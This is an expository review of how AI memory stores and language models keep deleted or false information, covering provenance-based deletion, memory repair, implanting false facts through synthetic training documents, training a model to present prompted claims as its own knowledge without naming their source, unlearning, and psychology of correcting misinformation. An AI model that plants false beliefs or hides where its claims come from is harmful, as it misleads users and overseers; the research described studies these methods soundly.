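When a user deletes a message, current products do not reliably remove what they wrote based on it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and the fact reappeared in its next reply. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and replied that it would not retain it, then mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history. Deleting the Gemini prompts that mentioned Paris left later replies in place, and a reader could still tell from them where the user lived. These are single demonstrations, but each shows a different place where a copy can remain.

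Ohrimenko built DeLLM, a system that records the provenance of every reply. When the model writes a reply, DeLLM stores a link to it from each message in the model's context. To delete a message, DeLLM follows the links forward and deletes everything it reaches. In one example, message 1 says that the user lives in Paris, and the model had it in context when it wrote replies 2, 4 and 8. Deleting message 1 also deletes those three replies and leaves messages 3, 5, 6 and 7.

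In a test with 100 invented people, the user shared ten facts and then asked the system to forget one. Before the request, GPT-4.1 nano answered every question about these facts correctly. Afterward, it still answered 96 percent of questions about the facts it was asked to forget correctly with an ordinary memory, but only 2.5 percent with DeLLM. A model that had never been given the facts scored 1 percent. DeLLM lost none of the facts that the user wanted to keep.

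Deleting every message with a similar meaning was much less effective. In a smaller test with 20 of the invented people, this method matched DeLLM only when it deleted so many messages that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8 percent.

Asking GPT-5 nano to forget another set of facts raised its accuracy on them from 89 to 95 percent when it used an ordinary memory. The requests had to mention the facts, which probably put the facts closer to the later questions. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect when a message cancelling an old value appeared near the question.

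DeLLM gives the model at most five earlier messages for each reply. If every reply had the previous exchange in its context, as in most chatbots, each would depend directly or indirectly on every earlier message, and deleting one message would mean deleting everything after it. Compared with letting the model read everything, the limit lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points on questions about conversations of roughly 60 messages. It raised accuracy by 2 to 21 points on questions about 440 longer statements concerning invented authors, probably because the model had less irrelevant text to read.

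### Deleting or rebuilding

A user who wants a secret forgotten may be glad to lose everything written from it. After a correction, the same approach would throw away conclusions that are still right. Suppose the assistant in the warehouse case has these entries in its store:

| Entry | Written from | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Message: the closet held paint | – | Replace with "the closet was empty" |
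| 2. Message: the fire exits were blocked | – | Keep |
| 3. Fact: paint was in the closet | 1 | Delete |
| 4. Summary: paint in the closet, exits blocked | 1, 2 | Rewrite from the correction and 2 |
| 5. Profile: the owner was careless | 4 | Rewrite from the new summary |
| 6. Plan: interview the paint supplier first | 3, 5 | Rewrite without the supplier |
| 7. Reminder: photograph the exits | 2 | Keep |

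The links from entry 1 lead to entries 3, 4, 5 and 6. DeLLM would delete all four, including the conclusion about the owner, even though the blocked exits still support it. Ohrimenko suggested regenerating summaries from their remaining sources but did not test this.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does rebuild such entries. It first takes every affected entry out of use, so that the agent cannot act on an outdated one during the repair. It then rebuilds entries from the remaining sources in order of dependence, with the summary before the profile that relies on it. An entry returns to use only if it passes a set of checks and everything it depends on has also been repaired.

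Rebuilding takes computing time, so the system also chooses which entries are worth the effort. Each has a net value of

w − λc

where w is how useful the entry is, c is what it costs to rebuild, and λ sets how much cost matters. The system picks the set with the highest total, on condition that the set includes everything its members need. With λ = 0.3, suppose the warehouse summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 10, while the profile has a value of 5 and a cost of 5. The summary's net value is 1 − 3 = −2, so it is not worth rebuilding for its own sake. The profile's is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Because the profile needs the summary and the total is 1.5, the system rebuilds both.

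Zhao and colleagues compared this with six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, on records of agents using software tools (ToolBench) and carrying out long tasks (MemoryArena). After a source changed, the existing systems left 69.8 to 94.3 percent of the affected entries in use. MemoRepair left none. That result follows from the design, since a system that withdraws every linked entry cannot go on using one, provided that no link is missing. How much it could rebuild is more informative:

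| What happened to the source | Rebuilt, ToolBench | Rebuilt, MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Corrected | 45.1% | 33.1% |
| Affected by a change to a tool | 36.5% | 17.0% |

These are shares of the entries the system considered for rebuilding, so most of those entries stayed out of use. Trying to rebuild everything possible would have recovered only slightly more. Corrections gave the best results because they replace the old source, whereas many entries cannot be recomputed once their source is gone.

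Checking rebuilt entries only for the right format let through 88.6 percent of those that should have failed, and checking only their performance on known tasks let through 29.8 percent. The full set of checks let none through, but an entry can pass every check and still be wrong in a new situation.

A provenance record shows which entries need attention, but the right response depends on what happened to the source. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, warn against always favoring the newest entry. They distinguish between facts that have changed, mistakes that have been corrected, and claims that seem to conflict but hold in different situations. For example, if the owner cleared the closet in March, rewriting a summary of a January inspection to reflect that would introduce an error.

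### Missing links and unnecessary ones

Repair by provenance record is very sensitive to missing links. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1 percent of them at random, 17.7 percent of the affected entries stayed in use. When they removed 5 percent, 61.8 percent did. A missing link can hide not only one entry but everything written from it. For comparison, if an entry were connected to the source by a single chain of 19 links, the chance of at least one being missing would be

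1 − 0.99¹⁹ = 17%

with 1 percent of the links gone, and 62 percent with 5 percent gone. These are close to the measured figures, although real records branch and rejoin.

The safest way to avoid missing links is to count everything in the model's context as a source, as DeLLM does. Ameur and colleagues compared this rule with one that linked each memory only to the three most similar items in the context. When they deleted 35 secrets, the narrower rule left traces of three, because the model had included a detail in a summary that the software had linked to other items. The full rule left no traces but erased 526 entries instead of 56.

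How much the full rule erases depends mainly on how much the model reads before it writes. If a memory has f original turns behind it and the user deletes a random share p of all turns, the chance that the memory has to go is about

1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

If 1 percent of turns are deleted, a memory derived from 100 turns has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one of its sources, compared with about 4 percent for a memory derived from four turns. The measurements closely followed the formula behind these figures. With Qwen2.5-7B, deleting 1 percent of turns erased 73 percent of derived memories when the model summarized whole sessions and reread earlier summaries, but only 3.8 percent when it wrote from four turns at a time. With the smaller model, writing from four turns also gave better answers, apparently because it left out less.

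Rebuilding the lost memories from the remaining turns recovered most of what the full rule had erased. On questions whose evidence had survived, the larger model's session summaries scored 27.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers before the deletion. Deleting 1 percent of turns lowered the score to 13.8, and rebuilding raised it to 27.9. Rebuilding took one call to the model for each affected session. A developer can therefore record more links than necessary and use rebuilding to restore what did not depend on the deleted source.

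Some connections between messages never pass through the model. A user might write "I live in Paris" one day and mention a regular run beside the Seine on another. Software that tracks the model's context has no link between these messages, because the user wrote both. Ohrimenko notes that a broader search could find the second message, but it would also return many that have nothing to do with Paris. Most of the cleanup attempts by Zhang and colleagues failed because of the same difficulty.

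Even a complete set of links does not show whether a conclusion needed all of its sources or whether any one would have been enough. For example, the record for the warehouse summary lists the paint and the exits but not whether the summary needed both. Doyle's truth maintenance system avoids this problem by storing each sufficient reason separately. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by hand and found an average of 16 combinations of messages that each implied the secret. A system should therefore withdraw the conclusion only when every combination has lost at least one message. An agent has no such list, so a model has to judge the conclusion again from the remaining information.

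Rewriting a summary from the surviving sources could also help a model keep conclusions that are still sound. The small models tested by Park and colleagues often dropped such conclusions when a user withdrew one of the reasons. A model that sees neither the claim nor its withdrawal might avoid this error, but none of these experiments tested that.

Ameur and colleagues point out that no deletion scheme for a memory store can remove information that other sources also contain, copies that left the system earlier, or what the model learned in training. An assistant that rewrites its summary of the fire without the false report may still suggest paint, because it learned in training that warehouses often contain it.

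## When a false claim has been learned in training

A model's weights contain no entry that a developer could delete to remove the link between warehouses and paint. Every batch of training text changes the same weights, and nothing records which batch taught the model what. Even a single change can have several sources, because a batch can contain several documents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) typically used batches of eight.

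Knowledge stored in a model's weights is the closest machine equivalent to source amnesia. If the training text names the source of a claim, the model can learn the source too, but only as another fact that it can lose or confuse. When a user asks where it learned something, the model can usually only infer an answer.

### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues taught false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to test how firmly it would hold them. One of the 24 facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then trained Llama further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

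They compared this with two other methods. One put the claim in the system prompt, using the most effective of 20 versions written by Claude. The other, AlphaEdit, directly alters the weights that connect a subject with something said about it.

Because a model can repeat a sentence it has only memorized, the researchers also tested whether models would use the false fact in other tasks. They asked for code for a smart oven, or for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. The document-trained and prompted models generally used the false fact in these tasks, but the AlphaEdit models mostly did not.

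Models that had learned a false fact from training documents were more likely to keep relying on it when challenged than models that had been given it in a prompt. When researchers told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles, reliance on the false fact fell greatly in prompted models but only slightly in document-trained ones. In a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions, document-trained models usually kept the false fact and often argued for it, while prompted models often gave it up.

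More reasoning did not reliably help either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, but none of the methods for lengthening its reasoning consistently weakened those facts. The model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in 10 percent of cases or fewer. In one case, it noted that 350°F was the common advice but still chose the implanted figure of 450°F.

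The prompted models probably dropped the false claim because the correct fact was still in their weights. A false note that an agent fetches into its context should also be easier to correct than a false claim learned in training, at least when the model has already learned the correct fact.

The researchers also looked inside the models. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones classified most implanted claims as true, whether they came from documents or from the prompt. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model holding 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, could still detect all but the most plausible claims learned from documents:

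| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Technical detail | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

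The probe's ability to detect a false claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probe may have picked up some other peculiarity of the training documents. But obvious falsehoods were also the easiest to argue the models out of. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

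### Teaching a model to drop the source

Training a model to treat prompted claims as learned knowledge can make the two harder to tell apart. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 10,000 false facts. Each document followed a system prompt that stated the document's false fact inside a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the tag or the prompt.

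On simple questions, the original model presented false facts from the prompt as its own knowledge 9 percent of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the figure to 65 percent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 percent. The original model often accepted the false facts too, but it almost always said where they came from. The training therefore taught the model to make a source monitoring error. A developer who rewards an agent for using its saved notes without mentioning them might produce the same error by accident.

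These claims were still less robust to user pushback than claims learned from documents. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source. This further reduced mentions of the source, but because the model was trained directly on that measure, it may have learned only to avoid writing them. They therefore checked the model's internal states for words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared no more often than when the model recalled true facts, which suggests that it was not internally representing the claims as false.

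### From the answer to the decision

A model that has learned a false fact may state it reliably but seldom act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. Comparison models received the same training with the true capitals. Each model then played a guessing game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. It answered seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was among four named cities. A fixed rule picked the card that best fitted the answers and could correct for one wrong answer.

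The table gives results, in percent, for four of the models. The first column shows how often each model rated the false capital as more likely than the true one when asked directly.

| Model | False capital, asked directly | False capital picked in game | True capital picked, after false training | True capital picked, after true training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 21.3 | 34.4 | 56.5 |
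| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 13.4 | 61.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 2.8 | 88.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 2.7 | 96.1 | 99.4 |

After false training, Gemma picked the false capital about 10 points more often than after true training, and the correct capital 26 points less often. Most of the extra errors were other cities. If some of a model's seven answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the card that best fits all of them may be Madrid. Checking the game only for mentions of Berlin would therefore miss most of the extra errors.

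Asking a model directly can also miss an effect of false training. After training on half as many false statements, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its pick changed from the true capital to the false one, so the training had weakened its preference for the true capital without reversing it.

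The false facts affected the model's decisions much less often in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments than in those by Slocum and colleagues, and the training texts are a likely reason. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents when they asked about the fact directly, but much worse when the model had to use the fact indirectly. Tian and Rizoiu trained on repeated short statements. Another possible reason is that their false claims about capitals contradict facts that a model has seen many times.

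Real misinformation usually contains more than one claim. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action, but only 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on these posts and then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183.

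The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. When passages used the phrase "arrests for arson", the model reported such arrests in 58 percent of its answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. It never reported such arrests when the passages gave the wrong number, 183, but referred to charges instead. Correcting only the number would therefore have left most of the false story in place.

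The claim that 183 people were charged kept affecting the model's replies after the model had almost stopped repeating it. As training continued, the number of replies that gave 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but the number of replies that led to a wrong decision about whether more than 50 or 100 people were charged rose from 78 of 96 to 86. The posts did not cause all of these errors, since the model trained on unrelated text also got 68 of 96 wrong.

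### Warnings inside the training documents

A developer who has to train a model on false documents could put a warning in each one. Slocum and colleagues added a line to the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. They also tried a longer warning that summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both warnings weakened belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label, calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

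The experiment compares the three groups needed to test continued influence. The original model never learned the claim, a second learned it from documents without a warning, and a third learned it from documents with one. For plausible claims, the model trained with warnings behaved much like the one trained without them, so the warnings removed little or none of the claim's effect. However, the warnings came with the claim, so the experiment tested whether a model would discount a claim while learning it, not whether it would revise one it had already learned.

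The model could understand the warnings, since it easily recognized the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. But training only requires a model to predict the next words, and most of the words after the warning belonged to a document that treated the claim as true. Learning the claim helps the model predict those words, despite the warning.

Slocum and colleagues did prevent the learning by training the model on conversations in which the system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. After this training, the model answered as if it had never learned the claim when that prompt was absent. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document only partly prevented the learning.

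### Learning which sources to discount

A model can learn from experience that a source is unreliable, without reading a warning. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this with two tags, each a random string of characters. In the first stage of training, one tag introduced definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and the answers to questions about xyz elsewhere in the data were true of Cleopatra. The other tag introduced definitions that the answers always contradicted.

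In the second stage, both tags introduced definitions of new names, with no questions to show which definitions were right. The model later answered questions about the new names better when their definitions had come with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source. The difference was small, but it became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was larger in bigger models.

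It is unclear how far models trained on ordinary text learn to weigh claims by their source. In one of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tests, the model learned even more from a tag it had never seen than from the reliable one, which they could not explain. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody, and found no difference in how firmly the model held the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the model hold them somewhat less firmly. A random tag that perfectly predicts whether a statement is right is a much clearer signal than a respected name, which appears beside both true and false claims. Sutradhar and Roger included true facts in their training data so that their tag would not become a sign of falsehood.

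*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports, based on tests with eight outlets, that models which process both images and text have expectations about the credibility of news brands. Models do not necessarily use such expectations well. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models changed their answers when told that a particular source had made a claim. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at taking a source's reliability into account. Overall, the models responded slightly more to a source's popularity than to its reliability.

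When these models first had to rate each source, the changes in their answers correlated at only 0.09 with an outside measure of reliability, but at 0.46 with their own ratings. The models therefore often misjudged which sources were reliable, and they only partly followed their own ratings.

Models can be swayed by a source even when they are told outright that it is unreliable. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions, along with an answer chosen by a predictor and the predictor's stated accuracy. If a predictor is right 25 percent of the time on questions with four options, its choice provides no evidence, and if it is never right, the option it chose must be wrong. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer in both cases. On average, they moved further when the stated accuracy was 1 percent than when it was 5 percent.

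### Retracted research papers

Journals issue formal notices when they retract papers, so science is a good place to check whether models learn about retractions in training. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed articles, 30 times each. Journals had retracted 173 of them, and the rest had attracted other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the articles received relatively high scores. The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether 61 claims from retracted articles were true, ten times per claim. About two-thirds of the answers were positive.

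There are several possible reasons why the model didn't mention the retractions. The notices may have been missing from the training data, or too rare for the model to learn from them. The model may have learned of a retraction but not recalled it when asked about the article's quality. Or it may have had the information available and still judged the article on its abstract.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models directly whether 161 of these articles had been retracted, giving them the titles and abstracts but no web access. Journals had retracted all 161 at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18 percent as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16 percent and DeepSeek R1 12 percent. A failure to mention retractions unprompted therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least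 for these models.

The models had learned something about the retractions. They wrongly labeled as retracted only about 0.1 percent of the articles in a large comparison set. All three recognized the same 14 retracted articles, whereas if they had guessed independently at their usual rates, the expected overlap would have been about half an article. But every model missed the same 125 of the 161 retracted articles, and it is unclear from these results whether the notices for those articles were missing from the training data or present but unused.

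The models seem to have learned some information that they could not easily recall. They often explained a wrong answer by noting that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which suggests that they searched the text they were given instead of drawing on what they had learned. The form in which a model learned about a retraction may also matter. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the order of words in a definition strongly affected whether models could use it, in line with earlier findings that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A model that has read lists of retracted papers might be able to name some of them but not recognize one from its abstract.

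The models trained by Slocum and colleagues learned a false claim even though every training document carried a warning, so finding a retraction notice in a model's training data would not show how the model treats the paper. A better test would use a model whose training data is public, select retracted papers whose notices appear in that data, and ask the model about each paper's status before asking it to assess the paper. A model that correctly reported the retraction and then praised the paper would have failed to use information it could recall.

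Even when the models correctly identified a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper to data fabrication and doubts about reproducibility. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing. Other models invented entire notices for articles that nobody had retracted. These errors resemble that of the patient who credited an invented fact to a newspaper, because the details were typical of the kind of source but wrong for the particular case.

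The models also could not have identified the retracted papers by finding their faults. When asked whether ordinary published articles contained clear methodological errors, they answered yes for 58 to 100 percent of the articles, depending on the model and journal.

Web access lets a model look up a retraction, but many tools do not do this reliably. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles in the summer of 2025. The researchers asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the retracted article, whether it was retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 articles. Three tools designed for research did not do so for any. The tools included between 2 and 8 of the 15 articles in their overviews without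 a warning.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* also reports that 21 chatbots failed to reliably identify retracted papers in a list of 132 references and gave different answers when asked again. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based 1. DeepSeek's low count may reflect a failure to find the papers rather than greater care, since ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about.

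A clear label in the text helps a model recognize a retraction much more than a notice in the training data does. Thelwall's comparison set happened to include three retracted articles whose titles began with the word "RETRACTED". Given the full texts, the three models recognized the retraction in 8 of 9 cases. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) notes that retracted work also keeps circulating among scientists, and that publishers' labelling determines whether search systems can respond to a retraction.

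### Removing or replacing what a model learned

A developer can try to change the weights instead. *Knowledge editing* replaces one association with another, such as Berlin with Paris. *Unlearning* aims to remove the influence of information without replacing it. Editing corresponds roughly to revision in the AGM theory of belief change, and unlearning to contraction, so unlearning is the appropriate method when a report is retracted as baseless and no correct account is given.

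The strictest standard for unlearning is that the model should be just as it would be if developers had trained it from the start without the unwanted data. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that a request to remove a fact often cannot meet this standard, because nobody knows which training documents contributed to it. Most methods therefore adjust the finished model to make a score like this one as low as possible:

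Score = (weight 1 × forgetting loss) + (weight 2 × retention loss) + (weight 3 × distance from the old weights)

In the simplest version, the forgetting loss falls as the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. The retention loss rises if the model gets worse at everything else, and a third term discourages large changes to the model. The developer chooses how much each term counts. A low score does not prove the information is gone, because the model may have learned only not to say it, and a different question may still bring it out.

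Editing, by contrast, changes too little. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a false story without changing the rest of the model's knowledge, and making many more edits did not reliably help. Such methods edit short statements that link a subject to an object, whereas the bushfire story combined a number, an accusation and an explanation of what had happened. A developer who edited only the number would face the same problem as one who corrects a note in a memory store but not the conclusions drawn from it.

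Further training on unrelated text does not reliably remove a false claim from a model. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, 2,048 further updates on data that left out the affected countries raised the number of answers beginning with a false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true facts restored models' direct answers but not always their ability to use those facts. In an experiment where false statements had replaced true ones, corrected models again preferred the true capital in at least 96 percent of comparisons. But in the guessing game they picked it only 10.8 percent of the time, below the 12.5 percent expected by chance. Models that had never learned the false capitals picked the right one 88.4 percent of the time after the same further training.

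The corrected models picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, so the old claim's continued influence does not explain this result. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost random, which suggests that the two rounds of training damaged the skill the game required. The result comes from three runs of one model. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7 percent. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that a correct answer is not enough to show that a correction has worked, and their results support this even if the worst case is rare.

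Training on varied documents replaced facts most thoroughly in these experiments, and a developer could use it to teach the truth. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per fact to write 40,000 documents. They found that plausible facts are easier to implant, so a true replacement should be easier to implant if it fits what the model already knows. But the method has side effects. Without countermeasures, the trained models brought up the implanted subject in answers that had little to do with it. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained this way on a single false fact became worse at distinguishing real people and places from invented ones.

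Correcting a false claim in a model's weights also leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. Xu and colleagues reviewed research up to August 2026 and conclude that tests of the model alone cannot show that information has been removed from the agent's memory store, caches and search indexes, or that it will stay removed after later updates. An agent whose model has unlearned a claim can still read it in an old note, and a developer who later trains the model on the agent's records may teach it the claim again.

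## Which corrections work in people, and whether they work in models

Psychologists have tried many ways to improve on a plain statement that a claim was wrong. Some make the correction easier to remember or believe, and others fill the gap left by the false claim. Most reduce the claim's continued influence, but very few have made people rely on it as little as those who never heard it. In language models, a remedy that works on a claim in the context often fails on one stored in the weights.

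### Offering another cause

If people keep blaming the paint because nothing else explains the fumes, an investigator could offer another cause, such as arson. Johnson and Seifert reported in 1994 that an alternative explanation eliminated the continued influence effect. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* treats that result as an exception. Meta-analyses confirm that corrections work better when they include an alternative explanation, but in later experiments people who were given one usually still mentioned the false claim. Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) write in *Vaccination against misinformation* that in some experiments the alternative did not help at all.

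The usual explanation, from the model-updating account, is that the new cause replaces the old one in the reader's mental model of the fire. But an alternative cause also gives participants something else to recall and write down when they read a question about fumes, so those who would have written "paint" only for lack of a better answer no longer need to.

Outside the laboratory, the person making a correction may have no alternative explanation to offer. For example, the police can establish that a closet was empty long before they know what started the fire.

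Guo and colleagues found, using changing identifiers, that strong models do well when a correction in their context supplies a new value. This is only indirect evidence, because a new identifier does not have to explain anything. Supplying the truth worked less well for claims stored in the weights. When Tian and Rizoiu replaced true capitals with false ones and then trained the models on the true ones again, the models' direct answers recovered but their decisions did not. Relative to the same amount of training on unrelated text, this correction lowered accuracy in the guessing game by 27 to 72 percentage points more in these models than in models that had never learned the false capitals.

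### Warnings and inoculation

On the retrieval-failure account, people could often find the correction in memory if they searched for it, so a warning that prompts a search should help. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) warned people at the outset that they might be misled. A specific warning that described the continued influence effect in detail reduced reliance on the retracted claim but did not eliminate it. According to Buczel and colleagues, combining a warning with an alternative explanation works better than using either alone, but still does not eliminate the effect.

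Warning people in advance is seldom realistic because nobody knows which reports will turn out to be false. A warning afterwards would be easier to give. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* notes that many experiments have tested such warnings on eyewitnesses, but its authors knew of none that tested them on continued influence.

*Inoculation*, named after vaccination, adds practice to the warning. People see a weak example of misleading information and its refutation, which should help them resist stronger examples later. Buczel and colleagues inoculated about half of their 137 participants. After a warning, these participants read about a debate over banning a substance used in food, and then read that several research teams had found it safe. They rated how strongly they still favored a ban, were told how much the false alarm had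 influenced them, and read about other examples of misinformation.

Everyone then read six short stories. In three of them, someone retracted the key claim, and the researchers varied the source of the retraction. In a story about a footballer accused of doping, the source could be the director of an anti-doping committee, who was informed and impartial; the footballer's manager, who was informed but had an interest in clearing him; or a popular commentator, who meant well but had no inside knowledge.

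Without inoculation, all three kinds of retraction reduced reliance on the claim by similar amounts but left it well above the baseline for stories that had never contained the claim. Inoculated people relied on the claim much less when the retraction came from the fully credible source, and their scores no longer differed significantly from that baseline. Inoculation helped only slightly with retractions from well-meaning but uninformed sources and had no clear effect on those from sources with a vested interest.

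Continued influence may therefore have disappeared in one condition, although a non-significant difference among 137 people does not prove that it did. Inoculated people also gave fewer answers that matched the claim when the story had never mentioned the claim, so they had become more cautious overall. The experiment cannot show how much the practice added to the warning. Inoculation raised belief in the credible retractions, which suggests that it worked at least partly by persuading people to accept them, not just by helping them remember the retractions.

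In models, neither kind of warning had much effect on the plausible claims that Slocum and colleagues had implanted through training, but a warning given afterwards worked well on claims in the prompt.

The closest thing to inoculation in models is training on practice cases. Park and colleagues found that this helped a lot with the kind of problem practiced but little with other kinds. Instructions alone also helped little. People seem to transfer the lesson more easily, since practice on a case about a food scare helped them with stories about fires and footballers.

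### Refuting the claim in detail

A *refutation* explains why a claim is wrong, which gives people a reason to believe the correction and more details to remember it by. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias* reports that refutations work better than plain retractions and apparently better than advance warnings, and that long refutations seem to work better than one-sentence ones. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, also recommends giving a detailed reason. It concludes, however, that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them.

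Refuting a claim after people have heard it also seems to work better than preparing them for it beforehand. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that both reduced reliance on false claims, but refutation was generally more effective. People in this study relied more on claims that a text stated than on those it implied, with or without an intervention. This does not fit Rich and Zaragoza's finding that implied claims are harder to correct.

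The manner of a correction matters less than its content. According to the consensus statement, corrections were equally effective whether their tone was neutral, affirming or rude, and whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or from another user. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that format made little difference.

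Models responded to detailed refutation much as they did to warnings. In Slocum and colleagues' debates, models often gave up false claims from the prompt but usually defended those they had learned from documents.

### Repeating the claim in order to correct it

A correction usually has to mention the claim it corrects. Researchers once worried that this would make the claim so familiar that people who read the correction would believe the claim more than people who did not. They called this the *familiarity backfire effect*, and the worry led to advice that corrections state the truth without repeating the falsehood.

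In recent experiments, Wong and colleagues found that students relied on a retracted cause significantly less when the correction explicitly reminded them of it. The reminder also helped them recall the original cause, the new one and the retraction. This is probably because seeing the two versions together makes the conflict obvious, so people can replace the old version with the new one.

Repetition without a correction is still harmful. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* concludes that people are more likely to report a false detail if they have heard it several times, regardless of how many sources it came from. The paper suggests that timing may explain why earlier studies found a backfire effect, because the correction came after a delay in the studies that found a benefit. But a long delay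 cannot be essential, because the students in Wong and colleagues' study read the claim and the correction within one short story.

Buczel and colleagues report that several retractions work better than one if people have heard the false claim several times, but not if they have heard it only once.

Mentioning the old information does backfire in some small models. Guo and colleagues found this with messages cancelling old values, and Ohrimenko found it with requests to forget a fact. GPT-4o showed no such effect in Guo and colleagues' test, so the problem may be limited to weaker models or particular tasks.

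### Explaining how the mistake arose

People who read that a closet was empty may wonder why anyone reported paint in it. Explaining the original mistake should make the correction more credible and easier to remember, so both main accounts of continued influence predict that an explanation will help.

In 2022, Connor Desai and Reimers used the warehouse story, told in tweets, to test whether a correction works better when it explains why the false report was made. The 365 participants read no correction, a plain correction, or a correction that attributed the false report to either an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. People who read no correction mentioned the paint and gas about three times as often as people in each corrected group. Adding an explanation made no detectable difference. People who read about an honest mistake made 0.89 times as many mentions as those who read the plain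 correction, but the plausible range was 0.56 to 1.32, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

A second experiment, with 158 people, again found no benefit. It added a story about a van crash, in which the false claim was that the driver had been drinking. Without a correction, people mentioned this claim about 19 times as often as they did with a plain correction, compared with 2.8 times as often for the warehouse story. The researchers had matched the two stories in length and structure and could not explain why the results differed so much. The result of an experiment that uses only one story may therefore depend more on the story than on the remedy being tested.

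An explanation may also have effects that cancel each other out. Learning that one person in a story lied gives readers less reason to believe the claim, but also less reason to trust whoever corrects it.

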